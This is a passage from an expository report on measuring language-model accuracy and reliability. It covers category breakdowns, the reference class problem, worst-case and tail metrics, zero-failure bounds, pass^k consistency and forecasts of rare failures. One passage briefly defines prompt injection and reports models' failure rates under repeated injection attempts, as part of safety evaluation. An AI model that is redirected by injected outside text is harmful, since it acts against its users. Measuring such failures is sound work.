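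For three recent models, estimates from the public log were within a factor of about 3 of the real rates on average, even though its conversations were two to three years old. That is useful for behaviours whose rates range from one in ten to one in 100,000, but it would be much less useful for accuracy. If the same factor applied to a factual error rate of 6%, the estimate might be anywhere from 2% to 18%, a range that easily includes both GPT-5.1 (8.8%) and GPT-5.2 (6.1%).

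Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for agent-related behaviour, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, as for other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats from before people gave models long jobs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI companies help build newer public logs from people who consent, and check them against private traffic. Until then, an outsider can compare two models on the same WildChat queries, but the result will be weighted by what visitors to a free website asked in 2023 and 2024.

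## What does reporting by category add, and where does it stop?

A usage-weighted figure helps only readers whose queries resemble the ones used to compute it. A developer can instead publish the accuracy in each category and let readers choose the weights. The overall accuracy is still Σ w_k · a_k, but each reader takes the accuracies a_k from the developer's table and sets each weight w_k to that category's share of their own queries.

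The earlier table of six accuracies is enough for users to choose between the invented models A, which is better at everyday help, and B, which is better at rare facts. They can weight each model's accuracies by their own mix of queries, without showing anyone the queries. Suppose 70% of an office manager's queries are everyday requests, 25% concern current facts and 5% concern rare ones. She can expect 93.1% accuracy from A and 91.5% from B, so she should choose A. A genealogist with a mix of 50%, 20% and 30% can expect 79.0% from A and 83.1% from B, so he should choose B.

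### From photographs to languages

Reporting by category became prominent in AI through research on faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by gender and skin tone. These are the error rates for two of the three programs:

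| | Microsoft | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All faces | 6.3% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% |

The overall error rates in the top row are as high as they are only because darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the photographs. On a set of photographs with 65% lighter-skinned men, 20% lighter-skinned women, 10% darker-skinned men and 5% darker-skinned women, Microsoft's program would have had an overall error rate of 2.0%.

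A year later, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, giving its intended uses and its results for separate groups and combinations of groups. Researchers call breaking results down this way disaggregated evaluation. The system cards quoted throughout this report are longer documents of the same kind.

An obvious way to divide a language model's results is by language. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports results on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, with the questions professionally translated into other languages. The model gpt-5-thinking scored 91.0% in Spanish and 80.6% in Yoruba, a West African language, which means it gave about twice as many wrong answers in Yoruba. The questions were the same, so differences in subject can't explain the gap.

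### The GPT-5.5 Instant figures

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it gave separate results for two kinds of query. On high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance, the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims.

Both numbers are relative reductions, so readers can't use them as the a_k in a weighted sum. A fall in false claims from 20% to 9.5% is a 52.5% reduction, and so is a fall from 2% to 0.95%, but the first removes 105 false claims in every thousand and the second about 10. The larger percentage reduction may not even be the larger drop in percentage points. If the error rate started at 10% on the high-stakes prompts and 30% on the flagged conversations, it fell by 5.3 and 11.2 points respectively.

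OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) plots the error rates by claim and by response but doesn't state them in its text. OpenAI warns, as in the Astra card, that these rates don't represent production traffic. The high-stakes set also combines medicine, law and finance, so a doctor can't tell how much of the 52.5% came from medical prompts.

### Too few questions

Dividing a benchmark into categories leaves fewer questions in each. If a model gets half of a category's 30 questions right, the margin of error is

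1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18

or 18 points, so its accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A comparison between two categories of this size has a margin of about 25 points.

The safety results in the GPT-5.5 Instant card show this effect in a real table. OpenAI scored the model on eight categories of disallowed content. Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, the share of acceptable responses fell from 90.4% to 82.7% on hateful content and from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which excludes the prompts that both models passed or both failed and checks whether coin tosses could plausibly have produced the split among the rest. It found the fall on sexual content statistically significant but not the larger fall on hateful content, probably because the test for sexual content used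 more prompts.

On extremism, the score fell from 100% to 94.3%, which wasn't significant either. The published scores are consistent with a set of only 53 prompts, of which the new model failed three. If both models were equally likely to fail, all three failures would come from the same model one time in four, so OpenAI had good reason not to read much into the fall. But a set that small would usually miss a real decline of the same size, so "no significant change" is weak evidence that the model is as safe as before.

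A statistician can make the estimate for a small category less noisy by pulling it towards the overall average. For example, if the model scores 80% overall and 50% on a category of 30 questions, weighting the two equally gives an estimate of 65%. This is a sensible guess if the model's accuracy is usually similar across categories. But if the model really is much worse at this category, the adjustment hides much of the weakness that reporting by category was supposed to reveal.

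### Who draws the categories?

Every query belongs to several categories, such as a subject, a language and a type of task. Ten subjects, ten languages and five types of task make 500 combinations. A benchmark of 10,000 questions would have 20 questions per combination. Measuring accuracy on every combination to within 5 percentage points would require about 200,000 questions.

Testers therefore usually report subjects and languages separately, which can hide poor performance on particular combinations. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's gender classifier had an error rate of 10.7% on women and 12.9% on darker-skinned people, but 20.8% on darker-skinned women. Separate averages can even hide a weakness completely. A model could score 95% on medicine in English and law in Hindi, but 75% on law in English and medicine in Hindi. With equal numbers of questions in each combination, both subjects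 and both languages would average 85%.

Merging categories can do the same. Suppose the developers of models A and B report current facts and rare facts together as "facts", in the chat app's proportions of nine to one. A scores 85.0% on facts and B scores 85.2%. The invented archive, where 90% of queries are about facts, would calculate an accuracy of 86.3% for A and 86.2% for B, and might well choose A. Its actual accuracy would be 55.8% with A and 69.1% with B.

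The numbers in that table and the archive's weights are all correct, but the calculation fails because the developers' "facts" category mostly covers exchange rates, while the archive's mostly covers forgotten composers. Someone could choose this grouping to hide A's weakness, but a developer who had never thought about archives could easily choose it too.

### The mix inside each category

The archive's mistake points to a more basic objection, which is that a category's accuracy also depends on a mix of queries. If P_k is the mix within category k, the category's accuracy a_k is A(M, P_k). Reporting by category therefore replaces one unstated mix with several smaller ones, each of which can mislead in the same way.

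Benchmarks in the same category can contain very different mixes of questions, so a model's score for "reasoning" can depend heavily on which benchmark is reported. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares one small model's scores on four benchmarks that all supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH.

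Reporting by narrower subjects doesn't necessarily help. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well language models estimate the probability of an outcome without being shown examples. Performance varied widely even between tasks built from the same dataset, and a model's general expertise in the subject didn't explain the variation. The paper concludes that users need to test a model on their particular task.

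A tester can keep splitting categories until the queries in each are nearly alike, but the margins of error grow with every split. At the limit, each query is its own category, and the table shows only which questions the model happened to get right.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability have argued about a version of this difficulty since the nineteenth century. To estimate the probability of a single event from statistics, we have to place it in a class of similar events and count how often the outcome occurs in that class. But every event belongs to many classes. The logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. These two statistics support opposite predictions for John Smith, an Englishman with consumption.

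Hans Reichenbach, who named the *reference class problem*, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The doctor would therefore use the class of consumptive Englishmen if enough of them had gone to Madeira. If not, the doctor has two classes that give opposite advice, and neither contains the other.

Many philosophers saw the reference class problem as a flaw in frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies within a class. Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that it also affects versions of the other main theories, including those that treat probabilities as physical tendencies or degrees of belief. He says some versions avoid it, but only by giving up any explanation of why probabilities should guide our decisions.

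Hájek separates the question of what the probability is from that of which probability to act on. His answer to the first is that probability is always relative to a condition. Smith has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, but none that belongs to him alone. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell the doctor which probability to act on. Similarly, writing accuracy as A(M, P) removes the puzzle about a model's "real" accuracy, but users still have to work out which P describes their own queries.

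*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that calling probabilities degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem, because we would still need to know which objective facts should constrain our beliefs. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) is more optimistic about forecasters who make many predictions at once. It argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for the whole set, though they cannot solve it for an individual prediction.

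Numerical forecasts are useful because they can be checked against graded answers. Suppose one forecaster sorts queries by subject and gives a model a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 queries correctly, while another sorts them by language and gives the same queries 60%. Once someone grades the answers, at least one forecaster will be clearly wrong and can correct the forecasts. Repeating this wherever they disagree should bring their forecasts closer together. But no finite amount of data can show that they have found the right class for a particular query, because that would require checking every possible way of dividing the data.

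### The generality problem

The theory of knowledge has a related puzzle about what it means for a way of forming beliefs to be reliable. *Process reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) ask which process counts as the one that produced a given belief.

In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The chain of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process can be reliable, and this chain belongs to countless types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is recognising a maple by the shape of its leaves, which is more reliable. A third is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction,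 which usually fails, although here the obstruction is a transparent window.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must pick out the relevant type by a general principle, instead of choosing whichever type gives the desired verdict in each case. Its verdicts must be plausible. And the principle must not covertly rely on another theory of justification, for example by sorting beliefs into those with good evidence and those without.

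Conee and Feldman argue that everyday types of process fail because there are too many of them and each is too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Adding details such as the light and the distance narrows the type, but the beliefs it covers still vary in how well justified they are. There are also too many scientific types, because a single process can be electrochemical, perceptual and visual at once. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

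One reply, which the philosopher Bishop argues for, is that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not just reliabilism. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answers that it is specific to process reliabilism and a few similar theories. Juan Comesaña has tried to solve the problem using an account of what it means to base a belief on particular evidence. According to *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015), he holds that any such account will also identify the relevant type of process.

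James Beebe's 2004 proposal is the closest to what a tester does. He suggested dividing a type of process until no further division would change how often it produces true beliefs. Critics replied that some further division will always change this, until each type contains only successes or only failures. A tester who kept splitting categories by the same rule would end up with an accuracy of either 0% or 100% in each one. According to PhilArchive's overview of the debate, it is still an open question whether any of the proposed solutions is satisfactory.

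The generality problem is less damaging to reporting by category than to reliabilism. A reliabilist needs a single relevant type of belief-forming process to determine whether Smith's belief is justified, while a tester can publish several overlapping sets of categories and let a hospital use whichever best matches its queries. The problem does mean, however, that no table of categories can be final.

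### Predicting success query by query

Zhou and colleagues rate queries by how much they demand of a model, rather than sorting them by subject. They then use these ratings to predict whether a particular model will succeed.

The study rates questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a person. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using a written rubric with examples for each scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

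To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that are at least as demanding on that scale as on any other, plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues shows how this differs from accuracy. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of 3,785 natural science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

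Ability profiles also help explain the four reasoning scores above. The DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires 2 or less on these scales, while OlymMATH's hard questions require around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH's easy questions, but the model does slightly worse on GPQA because it also requires knowledge of science.

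For each language model, the researchers train a separate statistical model that predicts success from the 19 ratings. They judge it mainly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 language models tested.

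| | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated demands, average | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Rated demands, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Rated demands, OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Llama model trained on the question text, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On new benchmarks, predictions based on the ratings rank a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong about three times out of four. They do better than the alternative in the bottom row, which took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor for each language model. Training with the ratings took four seconds on an ordinary processor. A benchmark's average accuracy gives every question the same chance of success, so it scores 0.5 on this measure.

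Microsoft's article *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This probably refers to the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is for familiar benchmarks, not new tasks. AUROC also isn't the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so someone who predicted success every time would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

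The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate as percentages, differing from the observed success rates by an average of about 1 point on familiar benchmarks and 4 points on new ones. A company could therefore rate a sample of its own queries, average the predictions and estimate a model's accuracy on its own mix without grading any answers. The estimate would be rough, and an error of 4 points is larger than model A's lead over model B in the chat app.

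It is also uncertain how well the predictions would work outside benchmarks. All the questions, including the "new" ones, came from benchmarks, whereas real users leave out context and make typos. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that problems from the same domain may differ in difficulty in the real world. Their scales also cover only text, and few of the questions are hard enough to challenge the strongest models.

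The last of these limits has become more serious as models have improved. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis published by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, looked at scores for 21 models and found that at least one had passed level 5 in every group of scales. No question is rated above 5, so the best models' scores depend on how reliably they answer questions that are easy for them. It included no Claude models because nobody had scored them.

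The same analysis identifies a flaw in how the method measures abilities. Suppose a question demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, and a model has abilities of 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because it doesn't know enough natural science. But formal science is the question's highest demand, so the failure lowers the model's formal science score and doesn't count towards its natural science score.

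Even with better scales, the 19 ratings would define a reference class. A predicted chance of 80% means the model succeeds on about four in five queries with similar ratings. If a query misspells a drug's name and the ratings don't capture the misspelling, the model's real chance of answering correctly could be much lower.

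## What can a worst-case figure say?

"Worst case" may mean the worst single query, the worst category, or the worst query mix within a stated set, and the three can give very different numbers. A worst-case figure therefore still requires a choice, though it can seem to avoid the problem of choosing weights because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of query is.

A buyer learns almost nothing about a model's accuracy from its worst single query. Every general-purpose model fails on something, so the lowest s(M, q) is always zero or close to it. Looking for the worst query makes more sense when testers worry about one specific behaviour that a model should never show, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

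The worst-category figure is the smallest a_k. For both invented models, the worst category is rare facts, where A scores 40% and B scores 60%. A model's weighted average cannot fall below its worst-category figure for any mix of the three categories, provided the queries within each category stay similar.

By this measure B scores 20 points higher, but A is better for most users. In the chat app, replacing A with B would prevent 40 wrong answers about rare facts per 10,000 queries but add 276 about other things. A company that knows its own mix of queries, and for which all errors are about equally harmful, should choose by the weighted average.

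Accuracy on the worst category is a better guide when nobody can predict the mix of queries, or when someone may deliberately pick the ones a model handles badly. It also suits services that must meet an acceptable standard for every group. A tax office, for example, can't make up for bad answers in one language with excellent answers in another. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) connects this reasoning to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

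Real models can also rank differently by their worst field than by their average. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks in five fields, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each agent talked to a simulated user, and software checked whether it had changed the right records and no others. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, against 61.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Opus 5 scored 50.0% in its worst field, travel bookings, while Sol scored 57.5% in its worst, support for a consulting firm's staff. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the 7.6-point gap between their worst-field scores has a margin of error of about 12 points.

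### The worst mix within a stated set

Hardly any buyer expects every query to come from a model's worst category. A buyer can instead list the mixes that might plausibly occur and ask how the model would do on the worst of them. If S is that set of mixes, the figure is

worst-mix accuracy = min A(M, P), over all P in S

Statisticians call measuring a model's lowest accuracy over a set S of category mixes "distributionally robust evaluation". If S contains only one mix, the result is an ordinary accuracy figure, and if S contains every possible mix, it is the model's accuracy on its worst category.

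Suppose the chat app's owner thinks that up to a tenth of its queries could change category. The worst case for either model would be for that full tenth to move from everyday help to rare facts. This would lower A's accuracy by 5.8 points to 89.6%, and B's by 3.5 points to 89.5%. If the owner expects larger changes than this, B is the safer choice.

Li, Namkoong and Xia use a set that doesn't require a list of categories. They consider every group of queries that makes up at least a share α of the data, and look for the group on which the model does worst. That group is just the α share of queries with the highest expected error rates, so the figure is the average error over those queries. In finance the same quantity is called *conditional value at risk*, and it measures the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. It can be written as

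CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(e(Z) − η, 0)] }

Z stands for a query's attributes, such as its subject, language and length, and e(Z) is the model's expected error rate on queries with those attributes. E is the average over all queries. The best threshold η is the error rate that separates the worst fraction α of queries from the rest.

Take model A in the chat app, with α at 20%. The worst fifth of queries consists of the current facts (18% of queries, with a 10% error rate) and the rare facts (2%, with a 60% error rate), so η is 10%. Only rare facts exceed it, by 50 points, and the formula gives 10% + (1/0.20) × 0.02 × 50% = 15%. A's accuracy on its worst fifth of queries is therefore 85%. Other values of α give:

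| Share of queries averaged, starting with the worst | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95.4% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| 5% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
| 2% | 40.0% | 60.0% |

The top row is the usage-weighted figure and the bottom row is the worst-category figure. A and B switch rank when α is about 21%, so the choice between them depends on how small a group the buyer wants to protect.

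Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting α to the share of a group that matters. On data about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they wanted good results for patients aged 50 or over in every racial group. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the patients, so they set α at 5%. A tester can also start from the lowest acceptable accuracy and work out the group size below which the model might fall short. If the chat app's owner needs at least 75%, A meets that standard for any group making up at least 6.7% of queries, and B for any group of at least 4.3%.

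This method doesn't require anyone to name the groups in advance, so it can find a weakness that appears only when attributes combine, such as low accuracy for patients of one race in one age range. But it considers only groups within the existing data. If no user of the chat app has asked about municipal bylaws yet, no value of α will show how the model would handle them.

Estimating the tail average is also harder than the invented example suggests. A tester sees whether each answer was right, but not the model's expected error rate on that kind of query. Averaging the worst 5% of results would give 0% accuracy for any model that gets at least 5% of answers wrong. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore train a separate model on part of the data to predict error rates from the attributes. They then compute the tail average on the rest of the data, correcting for mistakes in the predictions.

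### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate in each of 50 categories, and a tester asks 100 questions in each. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the lowest of the 50 will be about 83% on average. The tester will report a weak category where none exists. If they test that category again with new questions, the model will probably score about 90%.

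The bias grows with the number of categories. With five categories instead of 50, the lowest score would average about 86%. A developer who publishes a more detailed table will therefore tend to report a lower worst-category figure for the same model, even when the finer categories reveal no real weakness. Asking more questions reduces the bias. With 1,000 per category, the lowest of the 50 scores would average about 88%.

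A tester can remove much of the bias by using half of the questions to find the worst category and the other half to measure accuracy on it. The score from the second half is a fair estimate for that category, though chance may have led the tester to choose a category that isn't the worst.

Another method is the bootstrap, in which a tester repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results to see how much a figure varies. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction models, drew 1,000 such samples and recorded the worst patient group's result in each. The resulting interval accounts for uncertainty about which group is worst, but it doesn't remove the bias, because resampling adds noise to already noisy scores and so tends to push the lowest score down further.

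### What zero failures can rule out

Testers often hope to report that they saw no serious failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%.

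On a service that answers a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures a day. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 3 million trials without a failure. A test of 1,000 trials without a failure is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures a day.

The usual formula for a margin of error hides this problem. It gives a margin of exactly zero when a model passes or fails every trial, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. A table that reports a failure rate of "0% ± 0%" after 20 trials suggests certainty, although the true rate could be as high as 14%.

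A measured failure rate of zero can easily be misleading. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-6 Astra caused no service disruptions when it ran without its usual instructions to ask before taking consequential actions. With those instructions, it caused disruptions in 0.3% of cases. The instructions are supposed to make the model more careful, so the test without them was probably too small to catch a rare failure.

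The 3/n bound also applies only to queries drawn from the same mix as the test. OpenAI makes this point about its separate tests of whether models respect restrictions, saying that seeing no failures there doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a chance p of failing, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

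1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of failing on each attempt has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, so some safety tests report results for a stated number of attempts. OpenAI does this for prompt injection, an attack that uses text from an outside source to redirect a model. Averaged over the test scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one failure within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

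The chance of failure in a single attempt can't be worked out from the 8.5% figure alone. If every scenario had the same chance of failure and attempts were independent, the single-attempt chance would be about 0.6%. If Astra instead failed every time in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others, the single-attempt chance would average 8.5%. Over 150 attempts, the chance of at least one failure would rise to 59% in the first case but stay at 8.5% in the second.

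Scenarios and tasks usually differ from one another. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts by a model at benchmark problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across a benchmark can fall much more slowly, following a power law, because a group of very hard problems remains unsolved long after the easy ones are solved.

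Attempts at the same task may not be independent either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual formulas require each attempt to leave the outside world unchanged for the next one. An agent that cancels the wrong booking can't start over if somebody else has taken the room. A faulty software update can also make thousands of attempts fail together.

### Succeeding every time

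For work that nobody checks, one success in several tries isn't enough. If a model has a chance p of succeeding at a task, its chance of succeeding on all of k independent attempts is pᵏ. Testers call this pass^k, and they call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. An agent that runs a monthly payroll correctly 99% of the time has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. The value of k has to suit the job, because for any p below 100%, pᵏ gets closer to zero as k grows.

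Milletarì and Kundu explain that testers must calculate these measures for each task and then average them, because applying the formula to the average success rate usually gives a different answer. The difference can be very large. In the test of 507 business tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts. If every task had that chance of success, Astra would succeed on all 20 attempts in about one task in 50,000 and would practically always succeed at least once. In fact, it passed 231 of the tasks on every attempt and never passed 147 of them.

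| | Successful attempts | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Tasks passed at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

Astra and Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have nearly the same average score, but Astra is more than three times as likely to pass a task on every attempt. Kimi-K3 is the better choice if someone can recognise a failure and run the agent again. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher in its worst field than the other models do in theirs, but it passes only about a sixth of the tasks on every attempt. Two sensible worst-case measures can therefore favour different models.

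The third column comes from counting the tasks a model passed in all 20 attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues publish a slightly higher figure for Astra, 46.9%, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that failed once in 20 attempts still counts as 36% of a pass. They chose this method because a plain count can't distinguish between models that pass few or no tasks every time, but their method tends to overstate consistency.

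The 20 attempts also weren't exact repeats, because the simulated user, a smaller AI model, worded its replies differently each time. That makes the test more realistic, although the simulated user always cooperated and never changed its mind.

The gap also appears in programming. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores for passing a task at least once in three attempts were two to three times as high as scores for passing it all three times. Readers often can't see this gap in other research because, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the success rate for single attempts, too often from a single run.

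### Consistency and accuracy

A group at Princeton University has done the broadest study of how reliability differs from accuracy. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) describes it as covering 14 models, with twelve measures and more than 500 benchmark runs. The published paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

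The twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording or software, how well a model predicts its own failures, and safety. The researchers ran each task five times on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and the other was a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. To measure whether a model gets the same outcome each time, they calculated

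outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the model succeeded at a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. A model that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, so this measure can only supplement accuracy. Using only five runs also makes models look a little more consistent than they are. A model with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, instead of the 0 it would approach with many more runs.

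The study found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low across all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. Models generally coped well with technical faults such as a failed tool, but many did worse on reworded instructions.

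The researchers' overall reliability score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and self-prediction. Princeton University's *Agent*, an online results page for GPT-5.5, lists an overall score of 0.79 on one of the benchmarks, with 0.95 for robustness, 0.80 for self-prediction and 0.61 for consistency. For a business that needs the same result every time, the consistency score is more relevant than the average.

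Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But they calculate their safety score by multiplying how often a model breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A model that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes the mildest kind in 4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a tester should publish frequency and severity separately.

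Two models with the same accuracy may differ in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can route to a person, while the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would not need a separate measure of reliability, since a model that is always right is also always consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

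The business-task results support their reply but also suggest that consistency can improve quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol either always passed or always failed 29% of the tasks. Its successor, Astra, did so on 75%, though its average success rate was slightly lower. Some of that consistency may come from a single recurring problem, since Li, Ko and colleagues attribute 97% of Astra's failed attempts to errors in using tools or recovering from them.

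The Princeton study is also limited because it included few airline tasks and used only one harness per benchmark. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's wording, so they may have overestimated how consistent the models would be in ordinary use.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Nobody can run a billion test queries before releasing a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes an attempt, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, to predict rare failures from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will respond with a particular unwanted behaviour, which gives them more information than a count of failures. Two queries may both look safe after one try, even though one has a 0.1% chance of producing that behaviour and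 the other has a chance of one in a billion.

As testers draw more queries, the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and use the ten highest scores to fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least that high. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast for the riskiest query in a larger set. The researchers also estimate the chance of at least one failure over all queries, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each query has its own failure probability. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

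The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, and one test was whether the models would give out information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

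Some forecasts were far off. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one power of ten, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but a tiny probability can still matter over a billion queries.

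Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original sample. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require forecasting for a set a million times larger. They believe the line would extend that far but haven't tested it. Their test queries and forecast queries also came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when the query mix changes, for example because people learn which requests a new model will answer.

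## Can a single figure be defended?

Buyers and journalists want one number per model, and four serious arguments suggest this is possible. A single figure may rank models correctly even if its level depends on the queries. Either mathematical theory or economic statistics might supply a neutral query mix. Failing that, people could agree on a mix, as they have for the fuel economy of cars.

### When the order doesn't depend on the mix

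Let a_k and b_k be two models' accuracies in category k. On a mix with shares w_k, the first model's lead is

lead = Σ w_k · (a_k − b_k)

If one model is more accurate than another in every category, it has the higher overall accuracy under any mix, because the overall figure is a weighted average of the category accuracies. Economists call this *dominance*. If the other model is better in even one category, it scores higher overall on a mix made up mostly of that category.

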